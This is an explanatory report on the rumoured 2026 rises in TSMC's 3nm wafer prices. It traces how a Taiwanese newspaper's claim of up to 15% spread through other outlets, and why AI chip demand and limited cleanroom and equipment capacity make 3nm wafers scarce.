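# TSMC's reported 3nm price rises and the demand for AI chips

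## What is a 3nm wafer, and how does TSMC charge for it?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. It makes Apple's phone processors and the main families of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. In late May 2026 a Taiwanese newspaper, citing unnamed sources, reported that TSMC would raise the price of its 3-nanometre (3nm) wafers by up to 15% in the second half of the year and by another 5% to 10% in 2027. TSMC does not comment on prices.

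### The foundry and its market

TSMC was founded in 1987 and has never sold a chip under its own name. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC calls this commitment the foundation of its customers' trust. A chip designer can hand over its plans without helping a competitor. The arrangement allowed "fabless" companies to design chips without owning a factory. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, and its factories could process more than 17 million wafers a year.

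The research firm TrendForce estimated TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 70.4% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts it at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. Counterpoint Research, a rival firm, puts TSMC's share at 73% in both of the first two quarters of 2026.

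TSMC prefers a much wider definition, "Foundry 2.0", which includes packaging, testing and mask-making, as well as companies that manufacture their own non-memory chips. By that definition, it had 40% of the market in 2025, and Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects 44% in 2026. The narrower count is more useful for wafer prices, but it probably understates TSMC's position at 3nm because it includes old processes that many foundries can offer.

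### Wafers, dies and yield

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon. Wafers for advanced chips are 300 mm across, a size the industry also calls 12-inch. Machines build circuits on the wafer layer by layer, repeating the same design across its surface, and then a saw cuts it into separate pieces called dies. A phone processor may be a single die, while a large AI processor may combine several in one package.

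Some dies come out defective, and the share that work is called the yield. Yield matters to the buyer because a foundry sells by the wafer, so the buyer pays for the defective dies too. If 100 dies fit on a wafer and 80 of them work, each working die costs one-eightieth of the wafer price. If the yield falls to 50%, each costs one-fiftieth, and the silicon in every chip costs 60% more even though the wafer price is unchanged.

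TSMC earned about 87% of its 2024 revenue from making wafers, according to its *Form 20-F* (2025), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. Most of the rest came from packaging, testing, masks and design services.

### What the "3nm" refers to

"3nm" is the name of a node, or generation of manufacturing technology, and does not give the length of any particular feature on the chip. In *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Ahmad (2022) put the distance from one transistor gate to the next at 45 nanometres in TSMC's first 3nm process. That is 12% less than the 51 nanometres in the 5nm generation before it, although the number in the name fell by 40%.

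A new node gives the customer more computing from the same area and the same electricity. For N3E, the second version of its 3nm process, TSMC advertises a speed gain of about 20% over its first 5nm process (N5), a power saving of more than 30%, and about 1.6 times the density of logic circuits. The density gain for a whole chip is smaller, because chips also contain memory cells, which are no smaller in N3E than in N5, and analogue circuits, which shrink little. For a typical mixture of the three, Patel and Ahmad put the gain at about 1.3 times. They had also heard that an N3E wafer cost around 35% more than an N5 wafer. If both numbers are right, a transistor cost about 4% more on N3E than on N5, and customers were paying for speed and efficiency. Earlier generations had usually made transistors much cheaper.

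### Why the first version was costly and the later ones spread

TSMC sells a family of 3nm processes under the name N3. The original, which most of the industry calls N3B, was hard to make. TSMC prints the finest patterns on a wafer with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and each layer printed this way takes time on very expensive machines. N3B needed about 25 such layers, against 14 for N5. Some also needed double patterning, in which the machine exposes one layer twice because a single exposure cannot draw lines that close together. *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* (Shilov, 2023) explained that EUV steps are already expensive and that double patterning raises the cost further.

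TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, warned analysts in 2021 that N3 would cost more than N5 because of its technical complexity and the new equipment it required, in remarks SemiAnalysis quoted at the time. The yield was also poor, so customers got fewer good dies from each expensive wafer. Patel and Ahmad expected N3B to see little use beyond Apple and reported that several other companies had backed away from their plans for it.

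TSMC addressed N3B's problems in N3E by loosening some of the spacing, cutting the EUV layers to 19 and dropping EUV double patterning. This gave up part of the density gain, as James notes in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, but it made the process cheaper and improved the yield. Circuit blocks drawn for N3B do not work on N3E, so designers who had started on N3B had to redo them, and many firms skipped N3B for that reason.

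N3P avoided this problem. It is an optical shrink of N3E, meaning the scanners print the same patterns 2% smaller in each direction, which fits about 4% more transistors in the same area. Chips also run about 5% faster at the same leakage. Because N3P keeps N3E's design rules (the constraints a chip layout must obey), customers can reuse their existing circuit blocks. Shilov expected N3P to become one of the most popular versions, and AI companies have since adopted it, with Nvidia using it for its Rubin processors and Amazon for Trainium3.

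More specialised versions followed. The production dates below come from TSMC's annual report for 2025, which gives the status of each process.

| Version | Volume production | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| N3 (N3B) | 2022 | Dense, but costly and with low early yields |
| N3E | 2023 | Fewer EUV layers, better yield, slightly less dense |
| N3P | 2024 | N3E shrunk by 2%, with the same design rules |
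| N3X | 2025 | Higher voltage and clock speed, far more leakage |
| N3C | Expected in 2026 | Simpler, lower-cost process building on N3P |
| N3A | Qualified for cars in 2025 | Automotive version of N3E |

A reported percentage rise in "3nm prices" therefore covers several products that already differed in price. Patel and Ahmad thought N3B was noticeably more expensive than N3E.

Most 3nm wafers come from Fab 18, in the Southern Taiwan Science Park in Tainan. TSMC built the site in phases, the first three for 5nm and the next three for 3nm. In February 2025, it was the only factory on TSMC's list of operating plants with 3nm as its most advanced process. TSMC has since finished building a second plant in Arizona, where it is installing systems for 3nm production, and it also plans to offer 3nm at Kumamoto in Japan.

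### Who buys 3nm wafers

For the first few years, the buyers were mostly makers of phones and personal computers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) lists Apple (for the A17 to A19 phone processors and the M3 to M5 Mac processors), Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD now also buy 3nm wafers for AI accelerators, and according to the same source, AI takes more than half of the output in 2026.

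Apple and Nvidia, two of TSMC's largest clients according to Focus Taiwan, can commit to enormous volumes years ahead. Smaller chip designers cannot, so they may not pay the same price.

### How TSMC and its customers set the price

TSMC does not publish a price list. According to its Form 20-F, it sets prices with its customers "for specific periods of time", and some of these prices can change during the period to reflect market conditions. The filing does not give the length of a period, but it is most likely a year, since TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) describes TSMC as raising prices every year. Individual contracts may well run for longer or shorter.

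The mid-year price rise in the May 2026 report need not breach a customer's yearly price agreement if the terms allow changes during the period. Nobody outside the contracts knows how many customers have such terms.

Volume, design and technical specifications all affect what a customer pays, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Kicks Off 3nm Production* noted when it reported an early price rumour. Some customers also pay TSMC in advance to reserve a set amount of capacity. TSMC later refunds the money or credits it against their bills, on terms agreed with each customer. Two companies could therefore face the same nominal wafer price on quite different terms.

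The real prices are private, so every published figure is a leak or an estimate. The best-known early figure for 3nm was $20,000 a wafer. Tom's Hardware repeated it as an upper figure from "some reports" and told readers to treat it with caution. Patel and Ahmad, writing in the same period, flatly denied it and traced it to rumours in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes. Their own figure, the 35% premium over N5, also rested partly on rumour.

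TSMC's accounts don't contain enough information to work out the price of a 3nm wafer. In 2024 the company took in roughly $78 billion from wafers and shipped 12.9 million of them (counting smaller wafers as fractions of a 300 mm one), an average of about $6,000 each across everything from decades-old processes to the newest. According to the filing, 3nm accounted for 18% of wafer revenue that year, or about $14 billion, but the number of 3nm wafers isn't included. That revenue would correspond to about 700,000 wafers at $20,000 each, or about 940,000 at $15,000. An outsider with a good estimate of Fab 18's output could narrow the price range, which is roughly what the research firms sell, but the result would be as uncertain as the output estimate.

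Percentage changes are a little easier to find than price levels. Zeng, for example, wrote in March 2026 that TSMC had raised wafer prices by more than 5%. A customer can mention the percentage increase in its quote without revealing what it pays. But a percentage from one customer, for one version of N3 at one volume, can easily end up in a headline as the price rise for all 3nm wafers.

### Why a new price takes months to reach buyers

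A wafer spends a long time in the factory. N3 requires well over 1,000 process steps, according to *TSMC Roadmap Update* (Shilov, 2021), and the engineering site EmbeddedRelated notes that a wafer spends more time waiting between steps than in the machines. In 2021, Wei told analysts that mass production of N3 would begin in the second half of 2022, but that revenue would follow only in the first quarter of 2023 because of the time wafers take to finish.

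According to the trade site EMSNow, a finished wafer takes about 12 weeks to make on average, or 14 to 20 weeks with advanced processes. Cutting, packaging and testing can add another six weeks, for a total of up to 26 weeks from order to finished chip.

On those figures, a wafer that entered Fab 18 on 1 July 2026, at the start of the half-year in which the reported increase was to apply, would leave the factory between early October and mid-November. Its packaged chips would be ready between mid-November and the end of December. An AI accelerator then still has to go into a server, and the server into a data centre, so the first users of those chips would probably switch them on in 2027.

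The timing also depends on whether a new price applies to wafers started after a certain date or to wafers delivered after it, which TSMC has not disclosed. If it applies to deliveries, customers would start paying more immediately, for wafers already on the production line. TSMC generally books revenue on delivery, so that kind of increase could show in its accounts for the third quarter of 2026, while an increase on newly started 3nm wafers would hardly show before the fourth.

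## What did the May 2026 report say, and how good was its source?

The report came from Commercial Times, a Taiwanese business daily. The clearest English record of it is TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026), which the research firm's news desk published on 27 May. According to TrendForce, Commercial Times' unnamed sources expected TSMC to raise 3nm prices again in the second half of 2026, by up to 15%, and possibly by another 5%–10% in 2027.

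"Up to 15%" gives only the maximum increase, and the summary includes no average or minimum. The report would still be accurate if one small chip designer paid 15% more and Apple paid 3% more. It is also unclear which versions of N3 would cost more, or what starting price the 15% applies to.

The newspaper attributed the price rises mostly to demand. It linked the spread of 3nm from phone chips to AI chips with a renewal of AI servers that was just beginning. It said cloud providers such as Google and Amazon were also designing more custom chips, which also need 3nm wafers, to depend less on general-purpose GPUs. Fab 18 was very busy, and customers were still queuing even though TSMC had added capacity since the start of the year.

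Commercial Times also mentioned TSMC's expensive factories abroad and growing depreciation on advanced equipment. Given these costs, a higher 3nm price would help support the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. Institutional investors told the newspaper that 3nm was cheaper than 2nm for AI chips and more ready for mass production, because 2nm yields were still at an early stage. That would make it harder for a customer to avoid the increase by moving to the newer node.

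Customers might accept a higher price because of demand, and TSMC might want one because of its costs, but neither reason explains why the increase should be 15% rather than, say, 8%.

### How the claim spread

A day after TrendForce's summary, Nenni, the founder of the chip-industry forum SemiWiki, posted a longer English text there, *TSMC's 3nm chip projected a 15% price increase in the second half*. The post credits no newspaper, but it has the same figures and arguments as TrendForce's summary, so it is most likely a translation of the Commercial Times article. It attributes the claims in more detail than the summary does. The percentages come from "supply chain sources". According to makers of custom chips, the rise reflects a change in the whole market and not "a single customer's rush order". The point about margins comes from unnamed market analysts.

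TrendForce wrote that TSMC "is expected to" raise prices, while the sources in Nenni's text indicate that it "will". Either TrendForce softened the newspaper's wording or the translator made it stronger, so the more cautious wording may not come from the newspaper.

Other outlets went further, sometimes only in the headline. GMT8 Press' *AI chip demand is too hot!* says at the top that TSMC had "announced a 15% price increase". TSMC had announced no such increase, and the body of the article describes a plan in which the highest increase would be 15%. The article also says TSMC had to charge more to keep up its staff bonuses, which employees were arguing about that week. It credits this theory to unnamed industry analysts, and TrendForce's summary doesn't mention it. The article is careless elsewhere too, putting TSMC's first-quarter net profit at about a tenth of what its own earnings-per-share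 figure implies.

Sha's *TSMC Is Hiking 3nm Chip Prices Due to AI Demand* credited Commercial Times and kept the wording "up to 15%" in the opening paragraph, but a few paragraphs later called the increase "this fresh 15% hike".

The most misleading change came on 1 June, when AI Brief (2026) attributed to TrendForce the news that TSMC "has informed customers to budget for" the increase. TrendForce had not written that about the 3nm rise. The idea may have come from reports in late 2025 that TSMC had told clients about a four-year price plan, which AI Brief mentions in its next paragraph. The change makes the news of the 3nm rise sound much better sourced than it was in the May report.

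Some outlets reported the price rise cautiously. SemiMedia's *TSMC may raise 3nm prices* (2026), also from 1 June, described TSMC as "reportedly considering" a rise of up to 15%, and said the 2027 increase would depend on demand remaining strong.

The claim appeared again on 11 and 12 June. Sina's *台积电3纳米制程考虑涨价15%，月产能仍无法满足AI芯片需求* (2026), a Chinese item taken from the news site Jiemian, gave the expected 3nm rise as a flat 15%. It attributed the increase to higher prices from TSMC's own suppliers, a cause TrendForce's May summary had not mentioned. Sohail, in *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers*, wrote that demand "will force TSMC to execute a 15 percent price increase". TechNode went back to "up to 15%", citing industry insiders via the Chinese site Icsmart.

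All three give the same range for monthly 3nm capacity as the May report, and Sohail names Commercial Times as the source. A reader who saw all three could easily have mistaken them for independent confirmation.

Leakers, who post industry rumours online, often under pseudonyms, frequently contribute to stories like this, but no known leaker's post makes the May claim. The articles that give an origin for it name Commercial Times or another outlet. The previous autumn's reports did draw partly on a leaker, yeux1122, who posted on the South Korean platform Naver that TSMC's prices would rise 8% to 10% in 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Notifies Clients of 8–10% Sub-5nm Hike in 2026* (2025).

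### What was new compared with the 2025 price plan

The leaker's post was one of several accounts of a longer plan. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Flags 3–5% Price Hikes for Sub-5nm in 2026* (2025), published in early November, drew on Commercial Times, the Economic Daily News and the Taiwanese site TechNews. By their account, TSMC had been telling clients since September that it would raise prices on its 5nm, 4nm, 3nm and 2nm processes four years in a row, starting in January 2026. At the end of December, the Economic Daily News reported that prices would rise every year through 2029, with the first new rates due on 1 January, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Raise Sub-3nm Prices 3-10% in 2026* (2025).

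In another version, which DigiTimes reported and Tom's Hardware relayed in *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*, the increase depended on the type of chip. Customers who also bought older processes might get better terms, while those who wanted only the newest would pay the full increase.

The outlets agreed that prices would rise in 2026 but disagreed about how much.

| Origin of the claim | Reported rise for 2026 |
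|---|---|
| DigiTimes | 5% for phone processors, 7% for CPUs, 10% for large AI processors |
| Commercial Times and other Taiwanese outlets, early November | 3% to 5% on average |
| Economic Daily News, citing investors and analysts, November and December | 3% to 10%, depending on the node |
| yeux1122, November | 8% to 10% |

The figures may differ partly because they cover different things, since prices for AI processors could rise by 10% while the average increase was smaller. But DigiTimes' lowest figure is 5%, the top of the 3% to 5% range given for the average, so the two estimates are hard to reconcile.

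TSMC seems to have raised prices around the turn of the year. TechNode's *TSMC slows launch of new 3nm projects, encourages clients to consider 2nm* (9 January 2026) cites chipmakers who said that 3nm had become more expensive, but gives no percentage. In March, Zeng, the IDC analyst, put the rise in wafer prices at more than 5%.

An increase in the second half of 2026 would therefore be the second within a year, although the plan had described only one each January. It would also be much larger. In November, Commercial Times itself had expected prices for the 3nm family to rise by single-digit percentages each year and reach a double-digit total only over time.

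A 5% rise in January 2026 and a 15% rise that summer would increase the price by about 21% in a single year, nearly as much as the roughly 22% that four yearly rises of 5% would add between 2025 and 2029. Another rise of 5% to 10% in 2027 would put the price 27% to 33% above its 2025 level, compared with about 10% after two yearly rises of 5%. These figures are the upper end, for a customer that pays the full 15%.

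The 2027 rise of 5% to 10% was less of a departure. It is above the 3% to 5% average but within the wider range the Economic Daily News had given for 2026. Nikkei reported the same range for 2027 in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*.

All this assumes that the 15% comes on top of the January increase. The word "again" suggests that it does, but doesn't prove it. If the newspaper's sources were comparing with 2025 prices, a customer that had already accepted a 5% increase in January would face a further rise of at most 9.5%.

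### How much weight the report can bear

Many of TSMC's suppliers and some of its customers are Taiwanese, so a local business daily is well placed to hear about its prices. But "supply chain sources" could mean almost anyone. A chip designer that had received a quote would know what TSMC was asking, at least for its own chips. A company that sells chemicals or equipment to TSMC would probably know only what others in the industry were saying. The custom-chip makers in Nenni's text are the most likely to have seen a quote, but the text relies on them for the reason for the rise, not its size.

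The sources may also have had an interest in the story. A chip designer that plans to raise its own prices benefits if its customers have already read that wafers are getting more expensive. Shareholders like to hear that TSMC can charge more, and the article was at least partly for them, since two paragraphs of Nenni's text cover TSMC's weight in a stock index, foreign investors' trading of its shares, and the shareholder meeting due on 4 June. These possible interests are a reason to treat the highest number with some care, though they don't make the report false.

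TrendForce's summary includes only one remark by a TSMC executive, C.C. Wei, and it was about supply, not price. At a dinner with Nvidia's chief executive on 26 May, reporters asked Wei whether TSMC could meet Nvidia's needs. He answered that the company was already working very hard, and mimed zipping his mouth shut.

TrendForce's name gives the price claim less credibility than it might seem to, because the firm's news desk summarises other outlets' reporting and works independently of the analysts who publish TrendForce's own estimates of the foundry market. The 27 May item also includes a TrendForce estimate of TSMC's market share, so readers could easily mistake the price claim for TrendForce's own research.

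The nine articles above from May and June therefore amount to one piece of evidence, or perhaps two if Commercial Times went back to its sources in June. The new explanation about supplier prices suggests it may have. Even then, both pieces would come from the same newspaper and possibly from the same people.

Earlier reports of TSMC price rises have been more reliable about the direction of prices than about the size of the change. In June 2024 Commercial Times reported that TSMC planned to raise 3nm prices by more than 5%, and expected advanced packaging, which joins processor dies and memory in one package, to go up by 10% to 20% the following year, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Booming, TSMC Price Hikes Reportedly Imminent* (2024). By August, reports put the rise for 5nm and 3nm at 3% to 8%, including Zhitong Finance's *Taiwan Semiconductor is expected to increase its 5/3nm process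 pricing* (2024). Nothing public shows which estimate was closer, but the yearly rises that TechInsights describes suggest that both were right that prices would rise.

The 2025 reports also look right about the direction of prices. If Zeng's figure of more than 5% is correct, the average of 3% to 5% was too low, and the wider ranges were right partly because they were so wide. This slightly supports the May report, because it suggests that Taiwanese newspapers don't always exaggerate.

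The rumours about 2nm are less reassuring because the reported prices are hard to reconcile. In September 2025 Notebookcheck discussed a supposed 50% price increase for the new node, and TrendForce relayed a price of roughly $30,000 a wafer from the Economic Daily News. By early November, 2nm was rumoured to cost only 10% to 20% more than 3nm. Almost a year later *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*, an article by 董 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gave both the $30,000 price and the 10% to 20% premium. Both can be right only if a 3nm wafer costs at least $25,000. Tom's Hardware had listed rumoured 3nm prices of $18,000 to $20,000 in 2025, and even $20,000, raised by 5% and then by 15%, comes to only about $24,000. At least one of these widely repeated numbers must be wrong or refer to something else, and no public information shows which.

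Another report, from September 2025, said MediaTek was paying 24% more for its new chips and Qualcomm 16% more. PhoneArena's *TSMC is raising prices and you're about to pay for it* notes that nobody clarified what the new prices were being compared with. PhoneArena guessed that the comparison was with the previous year's phone processors, which TSMC made on N3E, while the new ones used N3P. If so, part of the rise was the cost of moving to a newer process. In May 2026, Sha presented both percentages as increases the two companies were already paying, without mentioning this uncertainty.

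Given this record, a reader at the end of May had good reason to expect 3nm wafer prices to rise in the second half of the year, but much less reason to expect a 15% increase. On 23 June, Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*, which drew on its own sources, called the 3nm reports "rumors in Taiwanese local media" and described a broader increase, apparently of 5% to 10%, on 7nm and every later node.

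## Why are 3nm wafers scarce?

Several families of AI chips moved to TSMC's 3nm process at about the same time, while phone and PC makers were still using it for their processors. TSMC had planned its 3nm factories before most of that AI demand appeared, and building more takes years.

### The AI chips that moved to 3nm

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues reviewed the main AI chips and found that nearly all of them used 3nm or were about to move to it.

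| Designer | Chips on 3nm | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Rubin GPU, Vera CPU | N3P; the previous GPU, Blackwell, uses a process from the 5nm family |
| Google, with Broadcom | TPU v7 and v8 | v7 was in production in 2025, and v8 follows in 2026 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | First wafers in early 2026, with output rising steeply in the second half |
| AMD | MI350X, parts of MI400 | MI400's compute dies use 2nm, and two kinds of supporting die use 3nm |
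| Meta | MTIA | Much smaller volumes |
| Nvidia, Broadcom | NVLink 6, Spectrum 6 and Tomahawk 6 switches | These connect accelerators to one another |

By 2026, the later versions of 3nm were cheaper and had better yields than the first, while 2nm production had only just begun. This made 3nm the natural choice for companies planning large chips for that year, and each could choose it without knowing how many others were doing the same.

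AI accelerators also create demand for other 3nm chips. A rack of Rubin GPUs contains Vera CPUs and switches, and Rubin is the first generation to use 3nm signal processors in the optical links between servers. In April 2026, TSMC told analysts that 3nm is also used for the base dies under stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI accelerators (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). By July, Wei was also describing a revival of CPUs in AI data centres, which he attributed to AI agents.

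Cloud providers added to the demand for 3nm wafers when they chose their own chips over Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, whose dies are made at 5nm. In 2026 a Blackwell was often the alternative to a Google TPU, and Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins that year. If Google fills a data centre with TPUs instead of Rubin GPUs, one 3nm chip replaces another.

The providers were also buying both GPUs and custom chips. According to the same article, they would have spent even more on computing if they could have found the chips, so a TPU or a Trainium3 adds to the GPUs a company can get rather than replacing them. Google also supplies TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

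### How much of the output AI takes

Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their count includes accelerators, the CPUs used with them, and network chips. Phones and PCs account for most of the rest.

These shares come from SemiAnalysis's own models of foundries and accelerators, and outsiders cannot check most of the inputs. The 2027 figure is the less certain of the two. It predates TSMC's April announcement that it would expand 3nm further, which would leave more wafers for phones. But expected AI demand has also risen since then. TSMC had forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage a year until 2029, and in July Wei said growth would be stronger, without giving a new number.

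Reported 3nm capacity, which the next part covers, averages perhaps 150,000 to 160,000 wafers a month over 2026 and about 180,000 in 2027 before any new factory contributes. Applying the shares in SemiAnalysis's model to those figures gives a rough estimate that AI would use 1.0 to 1.1 million 3nm wafers in 2026 and nearly 1.9 million in 2027, while other customers' use would drop from about 0.8 million to 0.3 million. More than half of AI's additional wafers would thus come from capacity that other customers had used the year before, and the rest from new capacity. Some of those customers were going to move to 2nm anyway.

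Phone makers are the most likely source of spare wafers. Memory has become so expensive that Chiam and colleagues expected phone sales to fall. They estimated that phone makers would use 437,000 3nm wafers in 2026. Giving up a quarter of those would free about 109,000 wafers, or roughly 6% of the year's output. Phone makers may free fewer than that, because TSMC mostly supplies chips for expensive phones, and Wei said in April that those were still selling well.

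TSMC does not report who uses its 3nm wafers, but AI chips probably account for most of the recent growth in 3nm revenue. The 3nm share of wafer revenue rose from 25% in the first quarter of 2026 to 30% in the second and 33% in the third. Revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, grew by about a fifth in each of those quarters, while smartphone revenue fell in the first two and recovered in the third. This evidence is indirect, because high-performance computing also includes PC processors and chips made on other nodes.

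### How many 3nm wafers TSMC can make

The monthly capacity figures come from newspapers and their unnamed sources. According to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026), citing the Economic Daily News, TSMC could process 120,000 to 130,000 3nm wafers a month at the end of 2025. It had raised its target for the end of 2026 from 150,000 to 180,000.

Commercial Times then put capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 in the second quarter of 2026. TechNode repeated the figure in June and added that TSMC still had a backlog of orders. It later cited an Economic Daily News report that TSMC might reach 180,000 "ahead of schedule", as early as the fourth quarter, which would be at most three months before the year-end target.

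If all these figures are right, capacity grew by about a third in the first half of 2026 and was due to grow by less than a tenth in the second. Growth may have slowed because TSMC had used up the space it could fill quickly, or the starting figure may be too low. Global Semi Research, a newsletter, summarised an interview in which an industry expert put 3nm capacity above 150,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. That would make growth for all of 2026 no more than 20%, compared with 40% or more on the newspaper's figures. A newsletter's summary of one interview is weak evidence, but the newspaper's sources are anonymous too.

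TSMC can also produce slightly more than its rated capacity. Chiam and colleagues expected it to use more than 100% of its 3nm capacity in the second half of 2026. Capacity is rated for normal operation, so TSMC can exceed it by getting more wafers through each machine or by sending some processing steps to other factories.

### Why capacity cannot rise faster

Chip factories already run day and night, so TSMC cannot make many more wafers by adding shifts. To increase output beyond small efficiency gains, it needs more machines and factory space.

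3nm wafers are scarce partly because TSMC has limited land for new factories in Taiwan. It gives priority there to its newest node, because that production has to stay close to the company's research and development. In 2026 that node is 2nm, so a new 3nm factory has to compete with it for sites.

Next comes the building, and its most important part is the cleanroom, a hall where the air is heavily filtered to keep dust off the wafers. Chiam and colleagues identified a lack of cleanroom space as the reason TSMC could not start more 3nm wafers. TSMC has nowhere to install additional machines until a new cleanroom is ready, and it says a factory takes two to three years to build.

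TSMC then installs and tests the machines. It has to order them well in advance, and the EUV scanners come only from ASML in the Netherlands. Once the machines work, TSMC needs another one to two years to reach its planned output.

TSMC's second factory in Arizona shows how long the steps after construction take. TSMC had finished the building by January 2026 and planned to install the machines that year. Even after speeding up the schedule, it expects volume production to begin in the third quarter of 2027, at least a year and a half after the building was finished, and full output will take longer.

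TSMC has given different impressions of whether the supply of machines is a problem. In April, Wei said the company was trying hard to bring deliveries forward. In July, finance chief Wendell Huang said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that "we do not foresee any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans", because TSMC worked with its suppliers long in advance. An analyst on the same call mentioned that ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV production for 2028. Those extra scanners would come too late for the factories that open in 2027.

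In October, Huang again described TSMC's early work with suppliers, but he acknowledged that machines were in tight supply and did not repeat the July assurance, according to the Chinese transcript that Wallstreetcn journalist 张 published in *台积电法说会*.

The two statements are compatible. Huang's assurance in July was about TSMC's existing plan, which could already have allowed for slow deliveries of machines. It doesn't imply that TSMC could build more, or sooner, than planned. The October statement is a better guide to how fast supply can grow, and TSMC had little reason to tell its shareholders about a shortage of machines unless there was one.

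Money is a much smaller obstacle. At the end of September, TSMC held about $126 billion in cash and securities, roughly twice its capital budget for the year.

### Why TSMC's investment lagged behind demand

The rush to build AI data centres began in late 2022, but, according to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. From 2023 to 2025 the company spent $101 billion, an average of about $34 billion a year.

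Part of the delay is the time a factory takes to reach full output, which by Wei's figures is three to five years from the start of construction. If TSMC had started a 3nm factory the week OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, the factory would have reached full output between late 2025 and late 2027. A faster response would have reduced the shortage but would hardly have prevented it.

TSMC's usual practice on capacity also contributed. It told analysts in April that it does not normally add capacity to a node once the node has reached its target. It would have set the 3nm target when the first version had poor yields and several customers were backing away, so a cautious number was probably reasonable. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean report on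 the October call. Even the lower estimates of 3nm growth in 2026 are well above that rate.

TSMC is careful about adding capacity because it carries most of the risk. A factory costs billions of dollars before it makes any wafers, and its costs continue even if orders don't arrive. Some customers pay in advance, but the others can order less if their own sales fall short of expectations.

Wei described this worry in January, when TSMC set a capital budget of $52–56 billion for 2026. When an analyst asked whether AI demand was real, he said he was "very nervous about it" too, and that investing carelessly would be a disaster for the company (TSMC, 2026). He had spent three or four months talking to cloud providers, who showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. He also checked their finances and concluded that they were very rich.

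He also asked the cloud providers about electricity for their data centres. They told him they had planned their power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. The cloud providers had a reason to encourage TSMC to expand, since if it built too much, they would have plentiful chips and TSMC would be left with idle factories. Their finances are better evidence of future demand than their assurances, though a customer that can afford the chips might still decide not to buy them.

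### New factories and other remedies

TSMC said in April that it would build more 3nm capacity, a departure from its usual practice. In July it confirmed plans for three additional 3nm factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and in October it added a fourth (Liu, *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*). The table gives the dates as of the October call.

| Factory | Start of volume production | Status |
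|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | On schedule |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 | Building finished, machines going in |
| Tainan, further factory | First half of 2028 | Announced in October 2026 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second factory | 2028 | On schedule |

In January TSMC had not decided which process its second Kumamoto factory would use, but by April it had chosen 3nm. The further Tainan factory is due to start less than two years after it was announced, though Wei says construction alone takes two to three years. So TSMC had probably started construction, or found room in an existing building, before it announced the plan.

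The expert in Global Semi Research's summary said the standard capacity of one phase of a TSMC factory is 25,000 wafers a month. If each of the four new factories were that size, together they would add 100,000 wafers a month, equal to more than half of the 2026 total. They would reach that level around the end of the decade if the last of them took two years to ramp up.

Until then, TSMC has to make more 3nm wafers with the equipment it already owns. It is converting 5nm machines in Taiwan to 3nm, which avoids the wait for new buildings and many new machines. But each conversion reduces 5nm capacity, which AI companies also need because Nvidia's Blackwell chips use the 5nm family of processes. Converting too many machines would therefore create a shortage of 5nm wafers as well.

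TSMC also shares work among its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines. Some steps in making a wafer don't need the newest machines, so a less busy factory can take over some of the layers. Wei said in January that using AI in the factories could also improve productivity by 1% or 2% at no cost. At 175,000 wafers a month, that would add 1,750 to 3,500 wafers.

In July TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to $60–64 billion. About 70% to 80% of this is for advanced processes, and 3nm has to share that money with 2nm and later nodes. Wei said the budget rose mainly because demand kept growing, but also because TSMC was now paying more for its machines. Some of the additional money therefore buys the same machines at higher prices, so the budget has grown faster than the capacity it will pay for.

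TSMC left its capital spending budget unchanged in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so to meet the budget it would need to spend another $19 billion to $23 billion in the last three months of the year, compared with $13.8 billion in the third quarter. If it falls short, delays in receiving machines or finishing buildings would be a likely cause.

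张 reported in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压* that in October TSMC was building or equipping about 20 factories at once, compared with its usual four or five. Those projects need many of the same suppliers and engineers, so a delay at one could easily spread to others. TSMC is also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory Elon Musk plans to build, on Wei's condition that TSMC operate the factory.

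### Is advanced packaging easing?

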